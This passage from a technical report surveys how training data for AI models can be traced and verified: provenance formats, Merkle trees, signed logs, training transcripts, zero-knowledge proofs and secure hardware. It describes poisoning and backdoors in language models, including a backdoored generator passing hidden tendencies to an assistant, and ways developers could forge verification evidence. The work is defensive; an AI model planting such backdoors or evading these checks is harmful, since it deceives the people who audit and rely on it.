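Unlike de-identified records, synthetic records do not correspond to particular patients. The hospital trains a generator on real records, uses it to write synthetic ones, and trains the assistant on those. An investigator who finds a wrong dose in a synthetic record has no original to look up, since the generator may have drawn on thousands of records. The most useful provenance record would identify the exact version of the generator, its prompts and settings, and its training data.

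A generating model can pass on a fault that was common enough in its own training data for it to learn. If a generator learned from the contractor's file of 1,000 answers, 20 of them poisoned, and reproduced the faulty pattern at the same rate, 100,000 synthetic answers would contain 2,000 wrong ones. This also undermines differential privacy when the hospital privately trains the assistant on the synthetic answers, because the guarantee counts the wrong answers as 2,000 separate records, even though one worker wrote the original 20. In the film-review test, private training stopped the attacks that used 67 poisoned examples but only about half of those that used 673.

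Applying differential privacy when training the generator makes more sense. The guarantee then carries over to everything the generator writes and to any model trained only on its output. The 20 poisoned answers would still count as 20, which is too many for a strong formal guarantee but perhaps few enough for clipping to suppress. Training the generator this way would not remove faults it picked up earlier, for example in pretraining without differential privacy.

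A generator with a backdoor may also produce normal records until its trigger appears in a prompt, so checking a sample made with other prompts would not reveal the backdoor. If the generator and the assistant derive from the same base model, subliminal learning can pass a tendency from the generator to the assistant through records in which no reader could find it.

### Does privacy help or harm integrity?

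One argument that privacy and resistance to tampering support each other is that reducing memorisation should help with both. Models learn rare examples partly by memorising them, and Lycklama and colleagues observe that this exposes private records and lets attackers plant backdoors on rare inputs. *PRECAD* (2021) applies this idea to federated learning. Participants must prove that they have clipped their updates, and this limit supports differential privacy and restricts what a malicious participant can do. The protocol needs two servers that do not share what they receive, which is difficult to guarantee when one organisation runs both.

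Differential privacy can also protect people from the effects of poisoning. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it protects a person's record in any dataset, including a poisoned one. Al Mamun and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their attack partly worked despite differential privacy. They argue that differential privacy limits each record's influence on the parameters but not the pattern of losses that reveals a secret. Their attack also worked in federated learning, where one malicious participant among ten could make the model leak the others' secrets.

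This cannot be true of differential privacy in general, because the guarantee covers anything an attacker can compute from the model, including its losses. More plausibly, the noise levels tested, which kept the models useful, gave a weak guarantee. With an ε of 8, the guarantee still allows an attacker to pick the right number from a list of nearly 3,000 equally likely ones about half the time. Such settings may still weaken a small poisoning attack, as they did in the film-review test, so a developer should not treat success against poisoning as evidence of privacy.

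Restricting access to data can also help limit tampering. If three employees can open a file instead of three hundred, fewer people can alter it and an intruder has fewer accounts to steal. But there are also fewer people who might notice an error, such as a wrong dose. Federated learning removes the central store of records that an insider could corrupt, but it gives every participant direct influence over the model.

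Rare cases provide the strongest argument that privacy and integrity conflict. To the server, a hospital with the only patients who have an unusual disease looks much like an attacker with an unusual trigger, because each persistently pushes the model towards an answer that nobody else's data supports. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a size limit cannot stop attacks on rare inputs without also preventing the model from learning genuine rare cases. Telling the two apart requires somebody to look at the records, which secure aggregation is meant to avoid.

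The hospitals could let an outside auditor inspect their records on site before training, so that no patient data leaves the building. The auditor would also need a way to confirm that each hospital then trained on the records it had shown. Otherwise, hospital C could show the auditor clean records and train on different ones.

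## Records of where data came from

The auditor in the last example could keep a hash of the records that hospital C presented and use it later to detect a substituted file. (Proving that the training run used the recorded file is harder.) But a hash only identifies a file. An investigator needs a provenance record to find out who wrote a wrong dose, when, and with what tools.

### What a useful record contains

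In the earlier example, a contractor's worker altered 20 of 1,000 answers about medicine doses. A useful record of those answers would include the contractor's name and a code for the worker who wrote each one. It would also include the time of collection, which matters even more for web pages. If somebody bought a lapsed domain in March 2025, pages that a crawler copied that January came from the old owner, but pages it copied that June are suspect.

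The record should list every transformation, with the version and settings of each program that cleaned, filtered or translated the text. An investigator who also has the original file can then run the same programs again, compare the result with the training file, and investigate any difference that the programs don't explain. If a model wrote or rewrote some of the text, the record should identify the exact model.

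A version number for the dataset lets the developer work out which models were trained on the altered answers. The name of a responsible person shows who approved each change. A hash links the record to one particular file. Without it, nobody can tell whether the record describes the data used in training or an earlier draft.

The record should also include licence and consent, but these mostly show whether the developer may use the data. An attacker can still release poisoned text under a permissive licence. These fields help an investigator only indirectly, for example when a contract shows who delivered a file. Fields for permitted uses, copyright status and the countries where a company may store the data serve only licensing and compliance.

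The level of detail also matters, because a single record for the whole file would lead an investigator to the contractor, while a record for each answer would lead to the worker. Storing the records is fairly easy. At 200 bytes per document, entries for a billion documents would take up 200 gigabytes, or about 4% of the size of the text if the average document has 1,150 tokens of four characters each. It is harder to get people to fill in the entries correctly and to decide how much to record about the workers.

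### The main formats

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A dataset's creators answer several dozen questions in prose about why they made it, how they collected and cleaned it, and who will maintain it. They also state whether the dataset relies on outside resources, such as websites, and whether anyone guarantees that these will stay the same. An honest answer would have warned users of the link-list datasets about lapsed domains. But software cannot easily check prose, and the creators are not asked for a hash.

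*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a machine-readable format of the same name for dataset records. Version 1.1 followed in January 2026. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) from MLCommons, the industry consortium that maintains the format, requires every record to include a licence, a creator and a publication date. A hash of each file is only "strongly recommended". These priorities make sense for a format meant mainly to help people find, load and lawfully reuse datasets, but a security team would want the hash to be compulsory.

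The new version can record provenance for a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example in the specification attaches an annotator's code, gender and age to every image label. The code could help an investigator find all the labels a dishonest annotator produced, but gender and age would only add personal information to the record.

In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published version 1.0.0 of its standards, which consist of 22 fields about a dataset's source, provenance and permitted use. A committee at OASIS (2026), a standards body, built on that version in a draft specification issued for comment in May 2026.

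SPDX and CycloneDX started as formats for software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a program's components. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to find which of its products contain that component. CycloneDX added support for datasets in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX followed in version 3.0 (2024). The table compares the formats by the fields described above.

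| Field | Datasheets | Croissant 1.1 | Data & Trust Alliance 1.0.0 | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Prose | Optional, down to single values | Yes | Originator and download location | Supplier and parent components |
| Time of collection | Prose | Optional | Range of dates | Dates built and released | No dedicated field |
| Licence and consent | Prose | Licence required, consent codes optional | Both | Licence | Licence |
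| Transformations | Prose | Optional | General method only | Prose field | History of changes |
| Generating model | No dedicated question | Optional | General method only | Link to another component | No dedicated field |
| Version | Prose | Recommended | Dates of this and the previous issue | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible person | Prose | Creator required | Issuing organisation | Originator and supplier | Owner, steward and custodian |
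| Hash | No | Recommended for each file | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the formats is enough by itself for a poisoning investigation. Croissant can describe the data in the most detail, while the two bills of materials are better at linking a dataset to the models and products that depend on it. A developer could use Croissant with a bill of materials and put the same hash in each, so that an investigator can trace a faulty model to its dataset and then to an individual annotator. This works only if the developer fills in the necessary fields, most of which are optional.

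### Government work on bills of materials for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in 2023 that bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, since AI is software. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 elements based on this idea, in work led by Italy and Germany. The list is voluntary and supplements the minimum elements for ordinary software, which CISA and agencies from more than a dozen countries updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

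Ten of the G7 elements describe datasets: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. The provenance element covers the data's origin, collection method, processing and labelling steps, and creator. This is a good list, but it treats data less strictly than it treats models. For a model, the bill of materials should give a version, a date and the hash method, which a relevant authority should have approved. Datasets have no separate elements for version, date or hash method. A supplier could therefore follow the guidelines while giving an undated hash made with MD5, an older, insecure method. For synthetic data, the guidelines cover how the data was created but do not explicitly mention which model created it.

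The working group accepts that a bill of materials does little by itself, and says companies must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. For ordinary software, these tools draw on public databases of known flaws. There is no comparably developed database of poisoned datasets, so a hospital with a complete list of the datasets used to build its assistant might have nothing to check it against.

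Australia's cybersecurity agency led work on another set of guidelines, on the AI supply chain, with seven partners including the NSA. A March 2026 revision added advice to quarantine and test outside data before use, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The full text, which New Zealand's NCSC-NZ issued under the same title, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, also advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials and to prefer models that come with one.

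Quarantine means keeping new data on isolated computers, which protects a company's network from malicious programs hidden in the files. Poisoned data, such as a false sentence about a drug, does no damage until a model trains on it, so here quarantine mainly gives the company time to test the data and wait for corrections from the source, as Carlini and colleagues suggested for Wikipedia snapshots.

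The guidelines overstate the evidence in one place. They say that joint reporting on AI data security confirmed that hostile actors are already poisoning training data. The document they link to, the NSA-led guidance from May 2025, calls such attacks "viable threats" but describes no actual case.

### Tying a record to the data with a Merkle tree

The simplest way to bind a record to a dataset is to hash the whole file and write the result in the record. If the file later fails to match, the developer knows that something has changed, but not which of a billion documents to look at. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this problem. A computer hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one value remains, called the root. For four records,

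root = H( H( H(r₁), H(r₂) ), H( H(r₃), H(r₄) ) ),

where H stands for the hash method. Real trees use something like SHA-256, but a toy method makes it possible to follow the calculation by hand. Let each record contain one dose. To hash a dose, multiply it by 7, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. To hash a pair of values a and b, calculate 3a + 5b, divide by 97 and again keep the remainder. Now suppose that an intruder changes record 3 from 5 mg to 50 mg.

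| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 (20 mg) | 43 | 43 |
| Record 2 (10 mg) | 70 | 70 |
| Record 3 (5 mg, then 50 mg) | 35 | **59** |
| Record 4 (40 mg) | 86 | 86 |
| Records 1 and 2 | 91 | 91 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 50 | **25** |
| Root | 38 | **10** |

The new dose gives 7 × 50 = 350, which leaves a remainder of 59. The value for records 3 and 4 was 50, the remainder of 3 × 35 + 5 × 86 = 535. It is now 25, the remainder of 3 × 59 + 5 × 86 = 607. The top value changes from 38, the remainder of 3 × 91 + 5 × 50 = 523, to 10, the remainder of 3 × 91 + 5 × 25 = 398.

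An investigator who has kept the original tree can trace the change from the root down to the altered record. The roots differ, so the investigator compares the two halves, finds that only the right half has changed, and compares the two records below it. Finding one altered record takes two steps among four records and about 30 among a billion. The figure is about 30 because doubling the number one 30 times gives slightly more than a billion.

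The toy method would be useless in practice because doses of 5 mg and 102 mg both hash to 35. An intruder could replace 5 mg with 102 mg without changing the root, a substitution that SHA-256 prevents.

A tree also lets a developer prove that a record belongs to a dataset without revealing the rest. To prove that record 3 was in the original dataset, the developer supplies the record and the values 86 and 91. Anyone can then calculate 35, 50 and finally 38, and compare the result with the published root. For a billion records, the proof needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

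A hash can reveal what a short record contains. A person who receives the value 86 could hash every plausible dose until one produced it, and so discover what record 4 contained. Developers can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. If a patient later has a record erased, data-protection law determines whether the developer may keep its hash.

The provenance entry should go into the tree with the text it describes. Otherwise somebody could change "worker 12" to "worker 15" in the entry without affecting the root, and lead the investigator to the wrong person. The NSA warns that tampering with a dataset's description can itself endanger a system.

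### Signed versions and append-only logs

Anyone can calculate a root, including an intruder who has just altered the data. To show which root is official, the responsible person signs it together with a version number and a date. The NSA advises that developers sign the original data and that whoever makes a later revision sign that revision, using signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. If the wrong doses first appear in version 1.3 of a dataset, the signature shows which key was used to sign that version.

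The NSA also recommends keeping these versions in an append-only log, to which people can add entries but in which they cannot secretly change old ones. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it:

entryₙ = H( entryₙ₋₁, rootₙ, signer, date ).

Changing the third entry would therefore change the fourth and every later entry. An administrator could still replace the entire log with a consistent forgery, unless a copy of the latest hash is kept outside the administrator's control, for example by a customer, by an auditor or in a public log. The hash reveals practically nothing about the data, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason not to share the hash.

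The NSA advises developers to create a new entry whenever they alter a picture and keep the result, even if they only crop or resize it. It also advises them to check the database's certificate before every training run, and to cancel the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. This would catch an intruder who edits files directly, but not an employee who signs bad data with a valid key.

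Entries in an append-only log cannot be deleted, but the NSA accepts that developers may need to remove old material. One solution is to put only hashes and signatures in the log and keep the data elsewhere. The developer can then delete a document and record the deletion as a new entry.

Developers can sign finished models in much the same way. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, with contributions from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The software hashes each of a model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list. A hospital that downloads the model can confirm that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The signature doesn't cover the training data, but the developer could include the dataset's root in the signed list. The developer would then be on record that the model came from that data, and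 would find it hard to present a different dataset after an incident.

### Checking data downloaded from links

For datasets distributed as lists of links, the NSA asks curators to publish a hash of every item. Users should then discard any download whose hash doesn't match. This would stop an attacker from buying an expired domain and replacing its images, but it would also reject many harmless images. Websites routinely resize or recompress images, which changes the hash even when a person would notice no difference.

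Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of this check on CC3M, the dataset of 3.3 million images in which they had found only one suspicious domain. About 2.9 million of the images were still online, but some 1.1 million of those no longer matched the originals. A user who enforced the check would have kept 1.8 million images, or 55% of the dataset, and almost all the rejected images would have been harmless. Someone who wants a large dataset might therefore leave an optional check switched off.

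Perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture is resized, would reject fewer images. But they are less secure, because an attacker can construct a different picture with a similar hash. A compromise that takes less work would be to accept exact matches automatically, discard mismatches from domains that have changed owners, and review a sample of the rest. The NSA also wants curators to download the items again periodically and examine any that have changed. Users would still depend on the curators' judgment, because a poisoned picture would pass the check if a curator missed it and published a new hash for it.

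For datasets that keep growing, the MLCommons specification recommends leaving out the hash of any file that the publisher expects to update, because every update would otherwise cause an error. Its example is a collection of stock prices with one file per year. The files for past years have hashes, but the current year's file does not, and adding new prices to it does not change the dataset's version number. An intruder could therefore alter an earlier price in the current file without causing a hash mismatch.

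The specification also describes a safer arrangement, in which the publisher writes a new file each day and never changes it, so that every file can have a hash. Otherwise, a developer can at least hash its own copy on the day of download and record the date.

Crawled web pages have no approved original to compare with. The NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to tamper with all of them. That would make it harder to plant a false dose through a comment on one forum. It would work less well against the Pravda network, which publishes the same claims on many sites, and it would discard an accurate page about a rare disease that exists in only one place. Developers also remove duplicates early, so they would have to count the sites first and keep the count in the provenance record.

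The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use it until a system for establishing trust exists. Few developers of large language models could follow this advice, because most of their training text comes from the web.

### Comparing datasets without sharing them

Two datasets that differ in a single comma have completely different roots, so a root cannot show that they are nearly the same. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype that the security company released in May 2025, estimates how much two datasets overlap from a short fingerprint of each. It measures

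J = records in both datasets ÷ records in either dataset.

The software first hashes every record. It then scrambles the hashes in 400 different ways and, for each way, keeps only the smallest result. Those 400 values are the fingerprint. Every record has the same chance of producing the smallest value, so the chance that two fingerprints agree at any given position is J. The share of positions that agree is therefore an estimate of J, with a typical error of

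√( J(1 − J) ÷ 400 ),

which is never more than 2.5 percentage points. About 95% of estimates should fall within 5 points of the truth.

Trail of Bits tested this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits. When it compared the training set with half of itself, the estimate was 52.5% and the true overlap was 50%. When it compared the whole collection with the test set, the estimate was 13% and the true overlap was about 14.3%.

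The company suggests that fingerprints could reveal when a model may have learned from compromised data. This depends heavily on the proportions. If a worker alters 20 of 1,000 answers, J falls to 980 ÷ 1,020, or 96%, and about 16 of the 400 values should change. But if an attacker replaces 250 documents in a billion,

J = 999,999,750 ÷ 1,000,000,250 ≈ 0.9999995,

and the chance that even one of the 400 values changes is about 0.02%. The clean and poisoned datasets would almost certainly have the same fingerprint, although their Merkle roots would differ.

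A small compromised dataset would also be hard to detect inside a large one. If a training set of a billion documents included all of a million-document dataset, J would be 0.1%, and two times out of three the fingerprints would not match anywhere. Datasig is better suited to checking whether two companies trained on largely the same data, and so might share a problem, when neither wants to show the other its files. Each would still have to trust that the other had calculated its fingerprint from its real training data.

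### Malicious software with valid provenance

In June 2026 a worm called Miasma spread through software packages whose signed provenance records were valid. Those records covered program code rather than training data, but a developer could issue the same kind of record for a dataset.

BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), a first-hand analysis written on the day of the attack, describes how an attacker used the account of a maintainer at the software company Red Hat to publish more than 30 infected packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript code. Installing one ran a program that stole passwords and keys. Each package carried a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and from what code it was built, and the signatures were genuine. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026), also a first-hand analysis, reports 96 malicious versions of 32 packages,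 all with valid provenance.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the number of packages and traces the attack to a malicious code editor extension that had compromised the account three days earlier. Red Hat found no infected package in any of its products. Its bulletin does not mention the attestations, so the evidence about them comes from the two security companies.

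Red Hat required review for changes to the main branch of its code. The attacker avoided this by creating temporary branches, which are separate copies of the code. Most existed for about a minute or less. BoostSecurity concluded that npm had checked that each package came from the right project and from a build file with the right name, but had not checked which branch the file was on. The attacker gave the malicious build file the expected name. BoostSecurity inferred npm's settings from what the attacker was able to do, without seeing them, but SafeDep reached the same conclusion.

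The attestations were accurate and named the temporary branches. Anybody who had compared those names with the branch that Red Hat used for releases would have noticed the problem, but apparently nobody did. The attestations failed to prevent the attack mainly because nobody had decided what a good one should look like. npm later deleted the infected packages, but the attestations remained in a public append-only log, where investigators could still read them, and they helped explain the attack.

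A company buying training data could make the same mistake by checking only that a delivery has a valid signature from the contractor. It should decide beforehand which keys, processing programs and reviewed versions it will accept, and reject everything else. This rule would have blocked the temporary branches, but not the 20 wrong doses the worker wrote, because those answers went through the contractor's normal process.

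### How complete and accurate the records are

The best evidence about the quality of dataset records concerns licences. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their origins. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and the error rate was above 50%. Licences are comparatively easy to record, and companies have a strong legal reason to get them right, so records of cleaning software or individual annotators are probably no better.

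In a later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, the group found that information disappears as people combine and republish data. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the original content in widely used datasets came with a ban on commercial use. A warning that some of the content was poisoned could get lost in the same way if each new dataset's record describes only the latest step.

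Records also go out of date, so a note that a site permitted crawling is of little use unless it includes the date someone checked. The Initiative examined 14,000 web domains in 2024 and found that within a year, more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web dataset, had fully barred AI crawlers.

Popular datasets are far more likely to have complete documentation. In a 2024 study, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 documentation pages for datasets on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had filled in every section that the site's community suggests, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But complete documentation is not evidence of honesty, because someone distributing a poisoned dataset also has good reason to fill in every section.

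Machine-readable formats have spread quickly since then. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata and says that Croissant's provenance features provide a detailed audit trail, but the number of datasets with metadata doesn't show how many have such a trail. Repositories can generate Croissant records automatically from existing documentation, so if a publisher never wrote down who labelled a dataset, its record can be valid without that information. The provenance features are also optional and appeared only in the latest version.

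Even the specification's opening example contains an error that would matter in a real record. It labels two file hashes as SHA-256, but each has 32 characters, the length of an MD5 hash, instead of 64. A program that checked the field's length would catch this immediately. The NSA recommends running such checks for completeness and consistency before training. They are easy to run, but they cannot detect a false entry that is well formed. To find out whether worker 12 really wrote an answer, somebody has to compare the record with the contractor's own logs.

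## Proving facts about a dataset that stays secret

A Merkle root published before training lets an auditor confirm later that nobody has changed the dataset. It does not prove that the developer trained the deployed model on that dataset, or only on that dataset. Hospital C, for example, could train on the clean records it had committed to and on a few hundred others it had not.

Outsiders cannot use membership inference to prove facts about a secret dataset, for the reasons Zhang and colleagues gave, so the evidence has to come from the training run itself. The developer can prove the calculations cryptographically, train on hardware that signs a statement of what it ran, or record the run so that others can repeat parts of it.

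### Training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to break agreed rules on training. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, developers would keep enough records to show inspectors how they arrived at those parameters, and authorities would track chip sales to prevent hidden stockpiles.

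Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for such records. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model processed it, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying orders and so round them differently. The verifier therefore measures

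error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance the parameters moved in the two runs.

If the parameters moved 10 units in both runs and ended up 0.4 apart, the error is 0.04. The verifier accepts any error that hardware noise could explain, so tampering passes if it moves the parameters no further than the noise does. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions later work that makes runs reproducible by removing this randomness.

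Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi and colleagues also looked for a cheap test that could cover every segment. They found that a language model briefly has an extra memory of text it has just processed. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

memory(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

This value usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades. Invented checkpoints do not show this pattern. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with 18 checkpoints, and the pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data in each segment added about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any segments the verifier re-ran.

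A dishonest developer can try to forge a transcript. One way is to join the start of one training run to the end of another, which hides whatever data went into the missing part. The parameters then jump abruptly at the join, and if the developer smooths the jump with made-up checkpoints, those fail the memory test. The developer might instead choose the starting parameters, or the content and order of the data, so that genuine training on the declared data leads to a model already made from other data. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the starting parameters and the order depend on the data itself, through a number called a seed:

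seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), random number ).

Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting point and the order of everything else.

These tests are weakest against small secret additions, which matter most to someone investigating poisoning. The verifier cannot test whether the model memorized a text that the developer left off the list. Re-running a segment revealed larger additions, such as program code that made up 5% of the segment, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. Choi and colleagues state that their method would miss small additions and inserted backdoors. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data does not exist in advance. It requires the developer to show the verifier the data, the code and the parameters.

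Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every update to the parameters instead of one checkpoint per thousand updates. Their software fingerprints the parameters before and after each update and adds the fingerprints, with a hash of the data, to a signed append-only record. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates. Training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. When Liu and Sharma added, removed or swapped training text, the software caught almost every attack large enough to count as meaningful poisoning.

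They had spread the changes evenly over the run, however, which makes them easier to catch. If k updates contain hidden data, the chance that a 1% check includes at least one of them is roughly

1 − 0.99ᵏ,

or 92% for 250 updates but only 1% for a single update. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted came to about 420,000 tokens, and one update in the GPT-2 experiment processed 491,520, so a developer could hide them all in one update of that size. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random, so their results do not show whether a backdoor planted all at once would last.

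The fast version of this system also relies on an obfuscated program, running on the developer's own computer, to sign the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. This is a strong assumption, because the developer can spend months reverse-engineering it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a hidden update is small. They can also show that a model's final parameters result from training on committed data. Anyone can check such a proof without repeating the training or seeing the data or the parameters.

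Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol, which Xia and colleagues describe as a basic component of these proofs, lets a verifier check a sum without adding it up. Take the formula

f(x, y) = 3x + 2y + 4xy,

and suppose the developer claims that its values add up to 14 when x and y are each set to 0 and 1.

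1. The developer sends g(x) = 10x + 2, which should be the sum of f over both values of y.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 12 = 14, picks a random x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 52.
3. The developer sends h(y) = 22y + 15, which should equal f(5, y).
4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 15 + 37 = 52, picks a random y, say 7, and calculates h(7) = 169.
5. The verifier checks against the developer's commitment that f(5, 7) is also 169.

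A developer who claimed a total of 15 would have to send a false g(x) to pass the first check. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x from a very large range would almost certainly expose the difference. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Real proofs also hide the formulas, which would otherwise reveal something about the data.

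A proof takes little computation to check but a great deal to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one update of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving time varies widely with the network and the method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites another system that took less than a second per update for a simpler network of about the same size.

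The largest model with a proved training step has 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves updates made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small additional tables of numbers. On one A100 GPU, proving an update based on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took less than four. Xia and colleagues put proving at about a thousand times slower than the training step itself. At that rate, proving a month of training would take more than 80 years on the same hardware.

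Part of the reason is that a number in such a proof can take up 256 bits instead of the usual 8 or 16. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one update of a model with 7 billion parameters, the software used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It could run on a single GPU only because it handled the layers one at a time.

Some newer systems need much less computation because they prove less. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Despite the paper's title, this does not prove which data trained the model. Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long its training lasted. An auditor could obtain a model's exact loss on a patient's letter but, as with membership inference, that would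 not prove that the letter was in the training data.

*ZKPROV* (2025), designed with healthcare in mind, ties a model to authorised datasets without proving every training step. This saves a great deal of computing, but the unproved steps could apparently include training on other records.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that encrypts the data it is working on, so even the machine's administrator cannot read or change it. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes a program when it starts and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer vouches for. If the program also hashes the training data it reads and the model it produces, a signed statement can link the code, the data and the model. *PAL*M* (2026) uses attestation this way to certify properties of large models on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

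Confidential computing slows training modestly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off. It slowed training by 13% for a model with 41 billion parameters and by 11% for one of a different design with about 43 billion. The slowdown was 24% when they trained the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers. The extra time went to encrypting traffic between the GPUs, a bottleneck that *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) had already found in an emulation.

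Large training runs use many machines, but the protection blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of working around this. *Atlas* (2025), a system for provenance records backed by secure hardware, leaves attestation across several training machines for future work.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, explains that users must trust the manufacturer not to have built a backdoor into the chip, to keep its signing keys safe and to have written firmware without exploitable flaws. They must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. That is reasonable for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company, but much less so when the developer owns the data centre, because the hospital wants to check the developer's claims. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that Intel's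 and AMD's attestation reports do not show where a machine is, and proposes combining them with evidence signed by the cloud provider.

Researchers have broken these protections repeatedly. SecurityWeek reported that the TEE.fail attack used a device placed between the processor and the memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, and that it could also defeat NVIDIA's protection. In September 2026, two further attacks showed how to forge attestation reports. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install and makes a server's memory silently discard new data. They used it to forge reports on Intel systems. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD systems, which requires the attacker to control the machine. A developer who could forge a report could train on anything and still present a signed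 statement that named only approved data.

Even when the hardware works perfectly, attestation shows only which program ran. If the training code downloads extra data halfway through, the attestation report will still be genuine. Someone therefore has to read the code beforehand and decide which version to accept.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) combines secure hardware with re-running. A secure processor gives the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs and repeats a random sample of them itself. The system is meant to show that a service trained with differential privacy.

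### The methods compared

| Method | What it shows | What the verifier sees | Added cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data roughly accounts for the model, apart from small additions | Data, code and checkpoints | 1.3%, plus re-runs | 1 billion parameters |
| Record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | A random sample of updates followed the declared procedure | A signed record, and the data if the verifier wants to check all of it | Up to 19% | 2 billion |
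| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | Every proved update followed from the committed data | The model's design and the commitments | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion, LoRA only |
| Secure hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | An approved program ran on data with a given hash | The code and hashes | 11–13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | 43 billion, in a speed test on one machine |

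The hardware figures measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security held and did not produce or check a statement about training data.

### A hospital network's question

Suppose a hospital network pays a developer to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model on 20,000 records from three approved sources. The network wants assurance that the developer used no records from anywhere else.

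Proving inclusion is fairly easy. A Merkle proof can show that a particular record belongs to the committed training set, and any of the methods in the table can then provide evidence that the developer trained on that set. But even 20,000 inclusion proofs would not show that the set contains no other records.

The developer can also prove that one known record is absent by sorting the hashes before building the tree. In the toy example from the previous section, the sorted hashes were 35, 43, 70 and 86, and the altered dose of 50 mg hashed to 59. If the developer shows that 43 and 70 are neighbours in the tree, 59 cannot be there. An auditor must be able to calculate the missing hash, so this check does not work if the developer has added secret random numbers to the records. It also misses a copy with one changed comma. Liu and Sharma's record supports a similar check, which lets a verifier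 with the finished model but not the training data test whether a specific text was used.

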